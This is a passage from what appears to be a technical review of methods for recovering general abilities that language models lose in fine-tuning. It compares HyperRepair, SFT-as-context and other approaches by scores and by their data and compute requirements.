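HyperRepair recovered about 62% of the lost average score, with 78% for Qwen and 50% for Llama. In a direct comparison, FAPM, a shrinking method, recovered much less. However, FAPM's results on LoRA models depend heavily on how many entries it deletes, and the comparison does not include plain interpolation.

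Unlike FAPM, HyperRepair was trained on labelled examples for the same 15 general tests, mostly from the tests' own training sets, so some of its improvement is new skill rather than recovered ability. For example, the Qwen model fine-tuned on a reading task scored 70.4% on ARC-Challenge after repair, compared with 51.4% for the base model. Such gains offset remaining losses on other tests when the scores are averaged.

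A simpler version gave every Qwen model the same correction network. Its general average was only 2.2 points lower, so most of the 7.2-point improvement did not depend on tailoring the repair to each model. Keeping the gate fully open raised the general average but lowered the target score.

### Using both models to answer

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) combine the fine-tuned and base models without changing either. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The base model then receives the question and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

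They tested 19 pairs of models. Eight of the fine-tuned models specialise in mathematics and eight in programming, all popular releases from Hugging Face. The team trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. These are average scores in each group:

| Test | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
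| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation, programming models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

Across all tests, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses in general ability. It can also combine fine-tuned and general abilities in one reply, such as a correct nutrition estimate in the language of the question. The researchers also gave the base and fine-tuned nutrition models their own answers as context. The base model did not estimate nutrition any better from English descriptions, and the fine-tuned model still replied in the wrong language, so a second attempt alone does not explain the benefit.

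These are unusually strong results on released models, where interpolation has had mixed success. But the two methods have not been compared directly, and this one takes extra compute on every question, because both models must run and the first may write a long chain of reasoning. The base model, which writes the final reply, also retains any knowledge that fine-tuning removed on purpose.

### What each method needs

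The methods differ at least as much in their requirements as in their scores. DG-Hard and SCALE, described earlier, appear here for comparison:

| Method | Access to the base model | Data | One-off computing | Control of the original training | Added cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | weights | tests for choosing λ | very little, plus testing | no | none |
| DG-Hard | weights | none | minutes | no | none |
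| SCALE | weights, with a separate LoRA delta | fine-tuning text | under an hour on one GPU | no | gates run for every token |
| Low learning rate or TALR | weights | target examples, tests of old abilities | one or more training runs | yes | none |
| EWC | weights | target examples, some old examples | a training run and importance estimates | yes | none |
| Replay | weights | target examples, old or self-generated text | a longer training run | yes | none |
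| Self-distillation as repair | weights of an earlier checkpoint | examples of the lost ability | a further training run | no | none |
| HyperRepair | weights | labelled general examples, several fine-tuned models | many training runs, then under a minute per model | no | a small network runs for every token |
| SFT-as-context | text replies only | none | none | no | two models answer every question |

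"Control of the original training" here includes being able to repeat it. A developer who still has the base weights and the target examples can use any method in the table. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually lacks its training data, and so can't use the three methods marked "yes".

DG-Hard and SFT-as-context can run without any data, but a developer still needs tests to find out whether they worked.

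Only two of these studies directly compare shrinking with the newer alternatives. Lin, Wang and colleagues compared averaging with gentler training and TALR, and Tang, Wang and colleagues compared FAPM with HyperRepair. Neither published a curve over λ. The older PAINT and alignment-tax experiments compared averaging with early stopping, penalties or replay over a range of settings, but on image classifiers and a three-billion-parameter chat model. The studies of retention-aware tuning, self-generated replay, self-distillation and SFT-as-context leave shrinking out of their main comparisons.

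The most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune one model at several learning rates, with and without replay, and then sweep λ for each resulting model. Researchers would choose every setting under the same limit on lost abilities, as Joshi and colleagues did for SFT and SDFT. This would show whether interpolation still adds anything after careful training or mainly repairs damage that a lower learning rate would have avoided.
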